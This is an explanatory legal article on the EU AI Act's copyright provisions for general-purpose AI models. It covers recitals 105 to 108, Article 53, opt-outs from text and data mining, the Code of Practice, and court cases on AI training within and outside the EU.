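# The EU AI Act's recitals on copyright, text and data mining, and training-data summaries

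## What do recitals 105 to 108 say, and what law do they rest on?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, adopted it in June 2024. Most of the Act deals with safety and fundamental rights, but a small part deals with copyright and applies to providers of general-purpose AI models. These models, such as large language models, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. A provider is the company or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

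All of the Act's copyright requirements for providers are in two short clauses of Article 53. Recitals 105 to 108, four numbered paragraphs in the Act's preamble, give the legislators' reasons for those clauses and some guidance on how to read them. The recitals are much longer than the clauses, and people often quote them in debates about AI training and European copyright, so their legal weight matters.

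### What a recital can and cannot do

Every EU regulation opens with a preamble, which contains the recitals, followed by the binding articles. Under the EU's *Joint Practical Guide*, the manual for drafting EU laws, recitals give concise reasons for the main provisions, and they must use non-mandatory language and contain no binding rules. This is why recitals typically use "should" where articles use "shall".

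The Court of Justice of the EU has taken the same view. In *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), Swedish authorities had prosecuted three people over the insemination of cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls. An EU directive stopped Sweden from refusing bulls that another member state had already accepted for breeding. But one of the directive's recitals warned against "impairment of the pedigree", and a Swedish court asked whether those words allowed a national ban anyway. The Court held that they did not, because a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify a departure from the actual provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), a dispute about export refunds on cheese, it added that no one can use a recital to read a provision in a way clearly contrary to its wording.

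Recitals still help to interpret the articles, particularly where an article is ambiguous, as the Irish lawyer Barry Scannell points out in *All AIs on the EU AI Act's Copyright Provisions*. So a recital can clarify a vague word, but it cannot create a duty that the articles lack. Recital 107 is an easy case. Article 53 requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content without specifying how detailed it must be, and the recital is a natural place to look for the answer. Recital 106 is harder, because it contains a sentence about training outside the EU that has no counterpart in Article 53. Scannell regards the mismatch as a source of unhelpful ambiguity.

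### The two binding duties

Under Article 53(1)(c), a provider must have a policy to comply with EU law on copyright and related rights (the rights of performers and record producers, for example). In particular, the policy must enable the provider to identify and respect opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". An opt-out is a rightholder's statement, under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, that others may not mine a work for data.

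Article 53(1)(d) requires a provider to write and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the summary confirms that the template is mandatory.

Both duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Article 53*, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, marks the changes that the Digital Omnibus on AI made to the Act and shows none in this article.

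Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the technical documentation that Article 53 otherwise requires, unless their models pose systemic risk. They must still meet both copyright duties because, according to recital 104, publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal what data the model was trained on or how the developer complied with copyright law. Under recital 109, duties should be proportionate. Smaller companies should have simplified ways to comply, and the duties of anyone who fine-tunes an existing model should be limited to the modification.

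Copyright law, rather than either clause, determines what a developer may copy. A provider that has no copyright policy breaches the AI Act even if it has never infringed copyright, and having an excellent policy does not rule out infringement.

### Why training needs a copyright exception

To train a language model on news articles, a developer first has to collect them. Its crawler copies each page by downloading it, and cleaning, storing and processing the text usually makes more copies. Quintais (2025) observes in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* that the stages from web scraping to fine-tuning often involve reproductions of protected content. Copyright reserves reproduction to the rightholder, so the developer needs permission or an exception.

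Some scholars rejected this reasoning, as Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* recounts. They argued that the reproduction right should cover only uses that exploit a work "as the work", such as reading or performing it. On that view, extracting statistics from a novel falls outside the right and needs no exception. The EU legislators preferred legal certainty and wrote express exceptions for text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

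Those exceptions are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), usually called the Digital Single Market (DSM) Directive. Unlike a regulation such as the AI Act, a directive takes effect through national laws, so a company in Germany relies on the German Copyright Act rather than the directive's text.

Article 3 of the directive allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and libraries, to copy works to which they have lawful access in order to mine them for scientific research. They must store the copies with appropriate security and may keep them for research purposes, including to verify results later. Rightholders cannot opt out, but they may protect the security of the networks and databases that host their works, as long as the measures go no further than that aim requires.

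Anyone, including a company, can use Article 4, *Exception or limitation for text and data mining*, for any purpose. Like Article 3, it requires lawful access, for instance through a subscription or because the work is freely available online. It also covers computer programs, which Article 3 does not. But users may keep copies only for as long as the mining requires. Under Article 4(3), rightholders can opt out by expressly reserving their rights "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for content that is public online, and a company then needs a licence.

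Both articles permit only copying and extraction, so a developer cannot rely on either to republish the works it has mined. Legislators wrote Article 4 before generative AI became a mass product, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers training generative models.

The Commission's draft of the directive contained only the research exception, according to Wolters Kluwer, and Article 4, which also allows commercial mining, was added during the legislative process. Scannell describes a practical problem with how the two exceptions interact. A non-profit research body can compile an enormous dataset under Article 3 regardless of opt-outs. A company that then mines the dataset for profit needs Article 4, so it must respect opt-outs that were attached to the original websites and that the dataset probably does not record.

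### What is in each recital

Recital 105 mostly restates this law. According to the recital, developers need vast amounts of text, images and video, copyright may protect much of it, and any use of protected content requires permission unless an exception applies. Where a rightholder has opted out, a provider must get authorisation to mine the work, as was already the case under the DSM Directive.

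Under recital 106, every provider that places a model on the EU market should have a copyright policy, regardless of where the training took place, so that no provider gains a competitive advantage in the EU from lower copyright standards elsewhere.

Under recital 107, the training-content summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". It should help rightholders and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights, with due regard for trade secrets. A provider might list the main databases it used and describe its other sources in a narrative.

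Under recital 108, the AI Office should monitor whether a provider has fulfilled the two duties, without assessing the training data work by work. Ordinary copyright enforcement continues separately. Article 53 places no such limit on the AI Office, so the recital again goes beyond the article it accompanies.

Each recital has its critics. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports on a joint letter to the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, whose signatories argued that the mining exceptions were never designed for use on the scale of generative AI. The same article describes recital 106 as central to a conflict over how far EU copyright rules extend. The Law Society Gazette's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that the template for the training-data summary may disappoint rightholders who want to identify and license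 specific works.

| Recital | Binding provision | Disputed point |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | Article 53(1)(c), with Articles 3 and 4 of the DSM Directive | Does a mining exception from 2019 fit the training of generative AI? |
| 106 | Article 53(1)(c) | Must providers respect EU opt-outs when they train outside the EU? |
| 107 | Article 53(1)(d) | Can rightholders find their own works through a general summary? |
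| 108 | Article 53(1)(c) and (d) | Is supervision effective if nobody checks individual works? |

### How the provisions entered the Act

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models and no copyright duties for their developers. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while Parliament was still working on its position. Parliament's amendments, adopted on 14 June 2023, included a new Article 28b on "foundation models", the term then in use. It would have required providers of generative models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their use of training data protected under copyright law.

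That wording would have been hard to follow in practice because copyright arises automatically, without registration, and no complete record exists of which works it protects or who owns them. A provider with billions of web pages would have had to work out which were protected before summarising them.

Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the final text differs from Parliament's in two ways. The summary now covers all training content, protected or not, so providers do not have to separate the two. Recital 107 still reflects the older version in describing the data to be disclosed as "including text and data protected by copyright law". The negotiators also added the copyright policy, which was not in Parliament's amendments. The law firm Freshfields reads the copyright additions as an apparent attempt to prevent a "race to the bottom" in AI training,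 which fits the reason the legislators give in recital 106.

### The Code of Practice

Article 53 contains almost nothing about what a good copyright policy looks like. Providers can consult the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for that, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and one on safety and security for the few that make the most advanced models.

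The Code is voluntary. Under Article 53(4), providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. Complying with such a standard would create a legal presumption that the provider conforms to the Act. Adhering to the Code has a weaker effect. By the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act and does not amount to compliance with copyright law.

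The copyright chapter consists of five measures. Signatories commit to:

1. draw up a copyright policy, keep it up to date and implement it;
2. copy only lawfully accessible content when they crawl the web, which rules out breaking through paywalls and crawling sites that authorities have recognised as persistent infringers;
3. identify and respect machine-readable opt-outs when they crawl;
4. reduce the risk that their models produce infringing output;
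5. name a contact point for rightholders and accept their complaints.

Earlier drafts contained stronger commitments, and Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* traces the changes up to March 2025. The second draft would have committed signatories to make reasonable efforts to assess whether third-party datasets complied with copyright. The third draft reduced this to reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers behind a dataset had respected robots.txt, a file websites use to give crawlers instructions. The final chapter has no measure on third-party datasets. This omission matters because Scannell expects opt-outs to get lost in ready-made datasets.

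Slaughter and May also point out that the Code's third draft required only "best efforts" to respect some kinds of opt-out, whereas the condition in Article 4(3) of the DSM Directive is absolute. A company training in the EU could therefore have met every commitment in that draft and still have lost the exception.

Providers sign the Code mainly for an easier relationship with the regulator. In a separate *General FAQ* on signing the Code, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. Providers that don't sign must report their own measures and are expected to explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers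 see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories also expect smaller fines.

The Commission confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool on 1 August 2025. Kroet (2025) reported that day that some 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, were among the first to sign. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. TechInformed reported that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest as "overreach", and that no China-based company had signed.

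The European Commission's list of full signatories has since shrunk from 28 in an earlier version to 21 in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* as of September 2026. Eight little-known organisations are no longer on it, and one, AI Studio Delta, has joined. The large developers that had signed all remain, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are still absent, and xAI must still show by other means that it meets the copyright duties.

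## Does the mining exception cover AI training, and how can rightholders opt out?

The duty to respect opt-outs presupposes that Article 4 of the DSM Directive is relevant to training AI models. Article 4 does not mention AI. The legislators make the connection in recital 105, but they word it carefully. According to the recital, developers may use text and data mining techniques extensively when they build and train models, "for the retrieval and analysis of such content". The requirement to get authorisation after an opt-out likewise refers only to mining.

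Neither statement equates training with mining. On a narrow reading, mining is only the gathering and analysis of pages that a developer does before training a model. The recital would then leave open whether the exception also covers copies the developer makes during training.

### The case for including training

The directive's definition of mining favours a broad reading, because it covers "any automated analytical technique" that generates information such as correlations. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and software adjusts the model's numerical weights to improve the prediction, so the weights end up encoding correlations in the text. The directive's recital 18 also mentions developing new applications or technologies as a purpose of mining.

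The AI Act is further evidence that legislators believed the mining exception in Article 4 of the Copyright Directive covers AI training. If it did not, providers would need permission for every protected work, whether or not the rightholder had opted out, and the duty to respect opt-outs in Article 53(1)(c) of the Act would have little purpose.

The Hamburg Regional Court accepted this argument in September 2024 in *Kneschke v LAION*, a case about a photograph in a training dataset. According to Bird & Bird's *Long awaited German judgment by the District Court of Hamburg*, the court cited Article 53(1)(c) against some German scholars who wanted to exclude training that extracts the content of intellectual creations. The court found that the legislators had "undoubtedly expressed" that the exception covers the creation of training datasets, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*.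 Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, also insists that training benefits from the exception, the think tank CEPA reports.

### The objections

A recital in the 2024 AI Act cannot settle what the 2019 directive means, since recitals are not binding even within their own regulation. Article 53(1)(c) is binding and so carries more weight, but it only requires developers to have a copyright policy and does not amend the directive. It is also compatible with the narrow reading, since opt-outs would still matter when a developer collects and analyses its data. The Act is therefore good evidence of how Parliament and the Council understood Article 4 five years later, which may persuade a court but does not bind it.

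Critics also doubt that an exception written before the generative AI boom suits the technology. Hoffmann (2025), in *Technological Determination of AI-Relevant Press and Copyright Law*, writes that the exception has struggled to keep pace. The broad definition of mining partly answers this criticism, because legislators who write "any" technique presumably expect new ones. But it does not answer a narrower objection. IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that the mining exceptions do not permit every kind of unlicensed AI development. A court could accept that training involves mining and still require a separate justification for other acts in the process.

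The three-step test in international and EU law also limits copyright exceptions. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. Applied strictly, the test might forbid such a broad use of Article 4. Copying much of the public web is hard to describe as a special case, and a publisher that could have sold training licences loses income if developers can train on its work for free.

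Article 4 may satisfy the three-step test because rightholders who want to sell licences can opt out. But if opt-outs regularly fail, rightholders lose the licensing income they were supposed to protect, and the exception becomes much harder to defend under the second and third steps. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post, argues that courts should apply the test case by case, and that proving unreasonable prejudice takes economic analysis rather than legal opinions.

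### The first case before the Court of Justice

The Court of Justice can decide the matter for the first time in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25). Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, claims that Google used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and reproduced them in answers to users. It relies on the press publishers' right, a separate right over the online use of news publications. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that the company does not claim copyright in the articles. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training.

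The two questions about training looked out of place from the start. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (2025) called training the "billion-euro question" but described its connection to the facts as "spurious at best". On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General (an adviser who proposes a solution to the judges), reached a similar conclusion in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the Court to reject both questions as hypothetical. Nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use the publishers' right covers.

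He answered them anyway, but warned that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

He first asks whether training needs an exception. He thinks that using protected works for training involves reproducing them, and he examines both the stages before training and the training itself. In a Google-funded study, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) disagree about the training itself, arguing that it encodes statistical patterns rather than fixing protected expression. Even if they are right, a developer still copies works when downloading them and would need an exception for that stage.

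Szpunar then interprets Article 4 by its text, context and purpose. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (CJEU, 2026), he concludes that the exception generally permits training on protected works. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two limits. Developers must respect opt-outs, and they need lawful access to the works, so they may not bypass technical protection or collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (unauthorised online collections of books and papers).

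Szpunar finds that training meets the three-step test because it is a special case, does not conflict with normal exploitation and does not unreasonably prejudice rightholders. He reaches this result despite conceding much of the rightholders' factual case. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026), a competition scholar's audit of the opinion, lists the relevant passages. Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue, but he also writes that individual licensing would carry considerable transaction costs and that copyright does not protect against competition as such.

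Schrepel counted 34 points in Szpunar's opinion that make claims about the market, 18 of them without a source. The only measurement of traffic, prices or substitution cited in these points is one disputed statistic. Schrepel accepts that several of the premises are standard and that lacking a source does not make a premise wrong. Still, two of the three steps are partly economic questions, and Szpunar answers them with little data.

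The European Copyright Society, a group of independent legal scholars, had urged the Court to be cautious. Its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* calls the reference "factually murky" and warns that the implications could be far-reaching. The society fears that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which mostly non-European multinationals offer AI as a service and the questions of creators' consent and pay remain unresolved. Declaring the training questions inadmissible, as Szpunar proposes, would avoid a premature ruling but leave developers and rightholders without an answer.

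Szpunar's proposed ruling mostly concerns chatbot answers. Gemini can retrieve web pages in real time and use them to write a reply, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. In his view, this can infringe the publishers' right if the chatbot gets around a paywall or another effective barrier, or if its answer reuses an article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Facts remain free to reuse. Like Company's example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary described a pool, with dimensions, that the article never mentioned. According to Rijo, the example does not appear to meet Szpunar's test.

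The Court has not ruled. Its judges began deliberating after the opinion, which does not bind them. Cornelißen reported in November 2026 that they had set no date for the judgment.

GEMA, Germany's music collecting society, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. In *GEMA v OpenAI* (11 November 2025), the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the mining exception does not cover copies inside a model. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* criticises the ruling and treats memorisation as an unintended error that may count as incidental.

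### What counts as a valid opt-out

Article 4(3) mentions machine-readable means for online content but otherwise leaves open which ways of opting out are appropriate. Websites mostly use robots.txt, a file that names crawlers and lists the pages they may not fetch. It was originally a way to manage access, so a site that wants to appear in search results but stay out of training data depends on companies providing separate controls, as Google does with Google-Extended. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar accepts both robots.txt and Google-Extended as suitable means.

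Rightholders can also opt out through metadata. A publisher can put a reservation in a web page's code, and a photographer can embed one in an image file, where it stays unless someone removes it. Many websites instead rely on a sentence in their terms of use, and courts disagree about whether that is enough.

The outcome of *Kneschke v LAION* depended partly on such a sentence. LAION is a German non-profit that compiles open datasets for AI research. It downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website to check the picture against its description, and included the link and description in a dataset. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated programs. Kneschke sued and lost in 2024, then lost his appeal in December 2025. The appeal court held that LAION could rely on the exception for scientific research, which rightholders cannot opt out of. As Freshfields explains,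 the court regarded compiling a training dataset as research in itself.

Both courts nevertheless discussed the terms of use, and Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* compares their views. The 2024 court suggested that a reservation in plain language could count as machine-readable if technology existed to detect it. The appeal court was stricter. It required that machines be able to interpret an opt-out, and Kneschke had failed to show that this was possible in 2021. The appeal court also limited its reasoning to the preparatory steps before training. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

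According to Cornelißen, Szpunar holds that terms of use can suffice if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. Like the appeal court, he asks for more than detection, but his test could produce a different result today. Language models have become far better at reading legal prose since 2021, so a clause that had no effect on LAION then might bind a developer now. That would help rightholders who don't know how to edit a robots.txt file. Developers would have to find each website's terms, work out which content they cover, and guess whether a court would consider the available tools reliable enough.

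### The search for a common standard

Measure 1.3 of the Code of Practice avoids some of this uncertainty by favouring signals that any crawler can read. Signatories commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respecting other suitable machine-readable protocols that a European or international standards body has adopted. Other protocols qualify if they are state of the art, rightholders use them widely, and the parties have generally agreed on them in discussions at EU level.

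Signatories must also publish information about their crawlers and how these handle opt-outs, and let rightholders receive automatic notice of changes. Signatories that run a search engine are encouraged, but not required, to ensure that opting out of training does not harm a site's search listing. Rightholders may still opt out by any other means the directive allows.

In December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on a list of generally agreed opt-out protocols. The list matters most to rightholders who cannot use robots.txt, the only protocol that Measure 1.3 names. Cornelißen reports that in November 2026 Szpunar described uniform standards as ideal and on their way, which suggests that the work was still unfinished.

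Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to voluntarily honour a common robots.txt signal against AI training. The signal does not cover live retrieval, so a publisher that uses it can still find its articles in a chatbot's answers. Schrepel cites Szpunar's observation that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them to prevent retrieval may also affect how a site appears in search results.

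*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, calls the opt-out model balanced because developers don't have to license every item and rightholders keep some control. But it says the model works only with clear criteria for what counts as a valid opt-out, which in practice means standardised, machine-readable reservations.

### Do opt-outs work in practice?

Rightholders complain that most opt-outs protect a location rather than a work. A newspaper's robots.txt file covers only its own site, not copies elsewhere. A songwriter whose lyrics appear on dozens of websites may control none of those sites. Szpunar's condition of lawful access helps against obvious piracy, but not where another site has a licence to show the work and allows crawlers.

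The complaint describes robots.txt fairly, but the law less so. Article 4(3) lets rightholders reserve the use of their *works* and does not mention websites, so one could argue that a clear reservation covers every copy of a work. But a crawler looking at one copy has no easy way to discover a reservation attached to another.

A central registry could close that gap by letting developers look up works instead of websites, and the Commission has arranged a feasibility study. The registry would need to reliably recognise altered copies and verify that whoever registers a work owns it. It could hardly become the only way to opt out, because the directive allows rightholders to opt out in any appropriate manner, and international copyright law forbids making the exercise of copyright depend on formalities such as registration.

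Timing is a harder problem because a rightholder who opts out today can stop crawlers that read the opt-out, but cannot recall copies developers have already made or easily remove a work's influence from a finished model. Article 4 of the directive offers some help by letting developers keep copies only for as long as the mining requires. A rightholder could argue that this forbids storing old web pages indefinitely to train future models, though a developer would reply that repeated training is part of the mining.

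Datasets compiled by third parties make it harder for rightholders to opt out. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has archived web pages for years, and model developers have used its archive heavily. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to those who place such models on the market, so publishing datasets does not by itself require Common Crawl or LAION to have a copyright policy. If a newspaper blocks OpenAI's crawler but not Common Crawl's, its articles may still end up in OpenAI's training data.

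The seriousness of the gap depends on the dataset. LAION's dataset consists of links, so a developer has to download the pictures itself and can check for opt-outs then. Common Crawl supplies stored pages, which a developer can use without visiting the original site. In either case, the provider's copyright policy must cover all its training data, and a commercial developer cannot rely on the research exception that protected LAION. Measure 1.3 confirms that copyright law continues to apply to content scraped by third parties. The criticism is therefore valid mainly as a point about evidence. The opt-out may still be legally valid, but both the provider and the rightholder may be unable to tell that someone ignored it. Szpunar's proposed solution is the public summary of training content that the AI Act requires of providers.

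Legislators could still replace the inference from recital 105 with an express rule on AI training. Article 30 of the DSM Directive requires the Commission to review the directive no sooner than 7 June 2026, and CEPA reports that Parliament is exploring whether to make AI developers license copyrighted content.

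## Must a model trained outside the EU respect EU copyright rules?

An opt-out under the DSM Directive has legal effect only where EU copyright law applies. Many of the largest developers are American or Chinese and can do all their copying and training outside the EU. If EU rules did not apply to that copying and training, these companies could ignore European opt-outs and sell their models in Europe, while a competitor training in Paris would have to exclude the same works or pay for them.

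Under Recital 106, providers should meet the duty to have a copyright policy wherever the copying for training took place, so that none gains an advantage in the EU market "by applying lower copyright standards than those provided in the Union".

Read closely, this extends only the duty to have a policy, not copyright law itself, to training abroad. But Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which makes the extension hard to interpret. If that law does not cover copying in the United States, a company that ignores French opt-outs there is arguably complying with it already, and its policy need not address them. On the other hand, Article 53(1)(c) specifically requires the policy to identify and respect opt-outs expressed under the directive, and a French newspaper has expressed its opt-out wherever the crawler is located. Much of the dispute among scholars is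 about which of these readings is right.

### Product safety against territoriality

The AI Act works largely like a product safety law. Under Article 2(1)(a), it applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. Similarly, a toy from a country that allows lead paint must meet EU limits on lead before a shop in Lyon can sell it, and few people would describe this as EU law governing a foreign factory. The comparison is imperfect because an inspector can find lead in a toy, whereas a company disregards an opt-out while making its model, and this may leave no trace in the finished product.

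Under the principle of territoriality, each country's copyright law governs only acts done in that country. Under Article 8 of the Rome II Regulation, courts apply to infringement claims the law of the country for which the rightholder claims protection. A publisher that claims protection in France can therefore rely on French law, but only against acts done in France. For copies made in the United States, the publisher has to rely on US law.

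Which court can hear a case is a separate matter. Quintais gives the example of *Hejduk*, in which an Austrian photographer sued a German company in Austria because people there could view the photographs on its website. The Austrian court could hear the claim, but only for damage in Austria.

The legal scholar Alexander Peukert illustrates territoriality in AI with a hypothetical case, which Quintais retells. A company does all its mining and training in Japan, where copyright law is more permissive, and then releases the model in the EU. A European rightholder sues because the company ignored an opt-out. It is uncertain whether a European court could hear the case. If it did, it would apply Japanese law to the training and probably find no infringement. Recital 106 is meant to remove the advantage a company would gain by training under more permissive law.

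### Four readings of the duty

According to Quintais, Giuseppe Abbamonte regards the copyright policy as a "market entry requirement" that follows from Article 2(1)(a), which is binding, so his argument does not depend on a recital alone. Malte Stieper and Michael Denga make a similar argument. They also argue that the AI Act gives the EU's copyright directives direct effect against private companies outside the EU, although directives normally bind member states rather than companies.

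But Stieper and Denga also hold that offering a model in a member state does not connect earlier copying abroad closely enough to that state. These two positions are consistent if the AI Act makes meeting the directive's standards a condition of sale but does not treat a breach of that condition as copyright infringement.

Article 2(1)(a) plainly brings an American provider under Article 53, but it leaves open whether the policy that Article 53 requires must cover copying in America. This is the weak point in Abbamonte's argument, which still relies on the recital to show that the policy must cover that copying.

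Eleonora Rosati would also give rightholders a copyright claim. As Quintais summarises her argument, copying during mining is functionally essential to training, so when a developer makes the model available in the EU, the copying is part of a broader process connected to the EU. She draws on Court of Justice rulings about where an infringement takes place. Her approach reflects commercial reality, because developers copy works in order to sell a model. If courts look at the copying in isolation, a company can choose which country's copyright law applies through the location of its data centre.

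Quintais replies that copyright law treats copying a work and making a model available as separate acts under separate rules, and that the AI Act also distinguishes training a model from placing it on the market. Another awkward consequence of Rosati's argument is that if selling a model in a country brings its training under that country's copyright law, a developer with customers in a hundred countries must comply with a hundred copyright laws for the same copies.

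Peukert's "intermediate solution" tries to respect both territoriality and the recital. It would make the duty in Article 53(1)(c) depend on whether the provider scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU, which ties the duty to something that happened in Europe. But a server's location is a poor guide to whose works are at stake. A French newspaper that hosts its site in Virginia would lose protection, and an American blog hosted in Dublin would gain it.

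The servers that crawlers contact are also hard to locate. Content delivery networks keep copies of a page on machines around the world so that it loads faster, and a crawler may never contact the publisher's own server. Quintais points to *Wintersteiger*, in which the Court of Justice refused to base jurisdiction on a server whose location was uncertain and required a "definite and identifiable place".

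Quintais thinks recital 106 goes beyond the article it is supposed to explain. Article 53(1)(c) requires compliance with EU copyright law, which he reads as applying only within its normal territorial limits, and a recital cannot extend those limits. If all the mining took place abroad, the provider has infringed no EU copyright. Even if the recital did create a duty, breaching it would violate only the AI Act. Quintais finds it odd to penalise a provider for disobeying EU copyright law when it has obeyed all the copyright law that applied to it.

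He accepts, though, that an American company must respect EU copyright law, including opt-outs, if any part of its mining, "most notably web scraping", has a clear link to EU territory.

Quintais's case seems strongest on copyright infringement, where he, Stieper and Denga agree that selling a model in Europe does not bring copying done abroad under EU law. His case is weaker on the AI Act. Article 53(1)(c) does not specify where training takes place, so a court could use recital 106 to settle the question without contradicting the text.

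### One model, four answers

Suppose a US company scrapes a French news site that has opted out through robots.txt. The site's server is in France, but the company runs its crawler, stores the copies and trains its model in the United States. It then sells access to the model to customers in Paris. Its copyright policy ignores opt-outs for material used for training in the United States.

| Reading | Is EU copyright infringed? | Is the AI Act breached? | Who could act? |
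|---|---|---|---|
| Market entry (Abbamonte; Stieper and Denga) | No, because selling the model in Paris does not bring the American copying under French law | Yes, because the policy must cover opt-outs wherever training happens | The AI Office |
| Functional link (Rosati) | Yes, because the copying belongs to a process that ends in Paris | Yes | The publisher, if a French court accepts the case, and the AI Office |
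| Server location (Peukert) | Only if a court treats the scraping as an act in France | Yes, because the server is in France | The AI Office, and the publisher if the scraping counts as French |
| Normal territorial limits (Quintais) | Not by the training, but possibly by the scraping | Only if French copyright law covers the scraping | Both if it does, and neither if it does not |

On the market-entry reading, the company has broken the law, but the publisher's position is still weak. According to Quintais, private parties cannot enforce the provider's duties under the AI Act and can only complain to the AI Office. The publisher could still sue in the United States, but an EU opt-out would not decide the case, which would depend on fair use, the flexible American exception to copyright.

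The last two rows depend on where scraping takes place, which is unclear because the French server sends the page and the American machine makes the lasting copy. If a court counts only the copy, the scraping happened in the United States, but if it also counts the extraction from the server, part of it happened in France. A company that wants to stay outside EU copyright law therefore has to consider its crawlers as well as its data centres, and Quintais warns that keeping every stage of the mining outside the EU would be difficult.

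If the company had instead downloaded the articles as part of a ready-made dataset from an American archive, it would never have contacted the French site. Under Peukert's test, as worded, the duty would not apply, because the provider itself did not scrape servers in the EU. On the market-entry reading, the source of the copies makes no difference.

### A German court judges training in America

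The Munich Regional Court considered some of these ideas on 31 July 2026 in a case between the collecting society GEMA and Suno, a US company whose AI generates music. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* describes the ruling. GEMA sued over six well-known compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno accepted that its training data contained them and that they came from YouTube through stream-ripping, which saves a stream as a permanent file and bypasses YouTube's technical protection.

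The court agreed to rule on the training that took place in the United States. Following the territoriality principle, it applied American law and concluded from its own analysis that fair use did not protect Suno, because simple prompts produced songs substantially similar to the originals and the service competed with them. It distinguished two American rulings in favour of AI developers, *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*, where nobody had shown such close copies or harm to the market. It ordered Suno to stop copying the works in the United States to train a music model.

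Bristows call this the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can lead to copyright liability in Germany. The ruling gives Rosati only limited support, because the court applied US law to the copying in America and German law to what happened in Germany. There, it found that Suno had stored models containing memorised songs on local servers and communicated infringing output to the public. The court's choice of law is close to Quintais's approach, but the ruling also shows that a European court can judge training done abroad despite the territoriality of copyright.

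The French publisher in the example could not simply copy GEMA's strategy. The Munich court based its jurisdiction over the American training on a German statute, which it read as giving a special forum to collecting societies but not to publishers or record labels. Suno could also appeal. The finding about local servers may be more useful to publishers. If the US company ran its model on machines in France and the model had memorised articles, a court that followed the Munich court's reasoning could find infringing copies there without ruling on the training. The Munich court also held that complying with Article 53(1)(c) and (d) does not relieve a provider of liability under copyright law.

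### The question in *Like Company v Google*

The Court of Justice may not have to decide this question in *Like Company v Google*, the Hungarian dispute over Gemini. Szpunar's opinion of November 2026 has a separate heading on whether EU law can protect rightholders against training outside the EU. It falls in the part on the two training questions he considers hypothetical, so his views there may be provisional.

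*An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (Guadamuz, 2026) reports that at the hearing in March 2026, Szpunar asked Google which law applies to training under Rome II. Google's lawyers answered that Hungarian law might apply to a chatbot's answer but could not apply to training done elsewhere, and that a court must examine each act separately. Szpunar then suggested that locating the damage might require looking at all the actions that led to an infringement, and cited *Acacia*, a case about design rights. He compared the situation to copying a book without permission in one country and distributing it in another.

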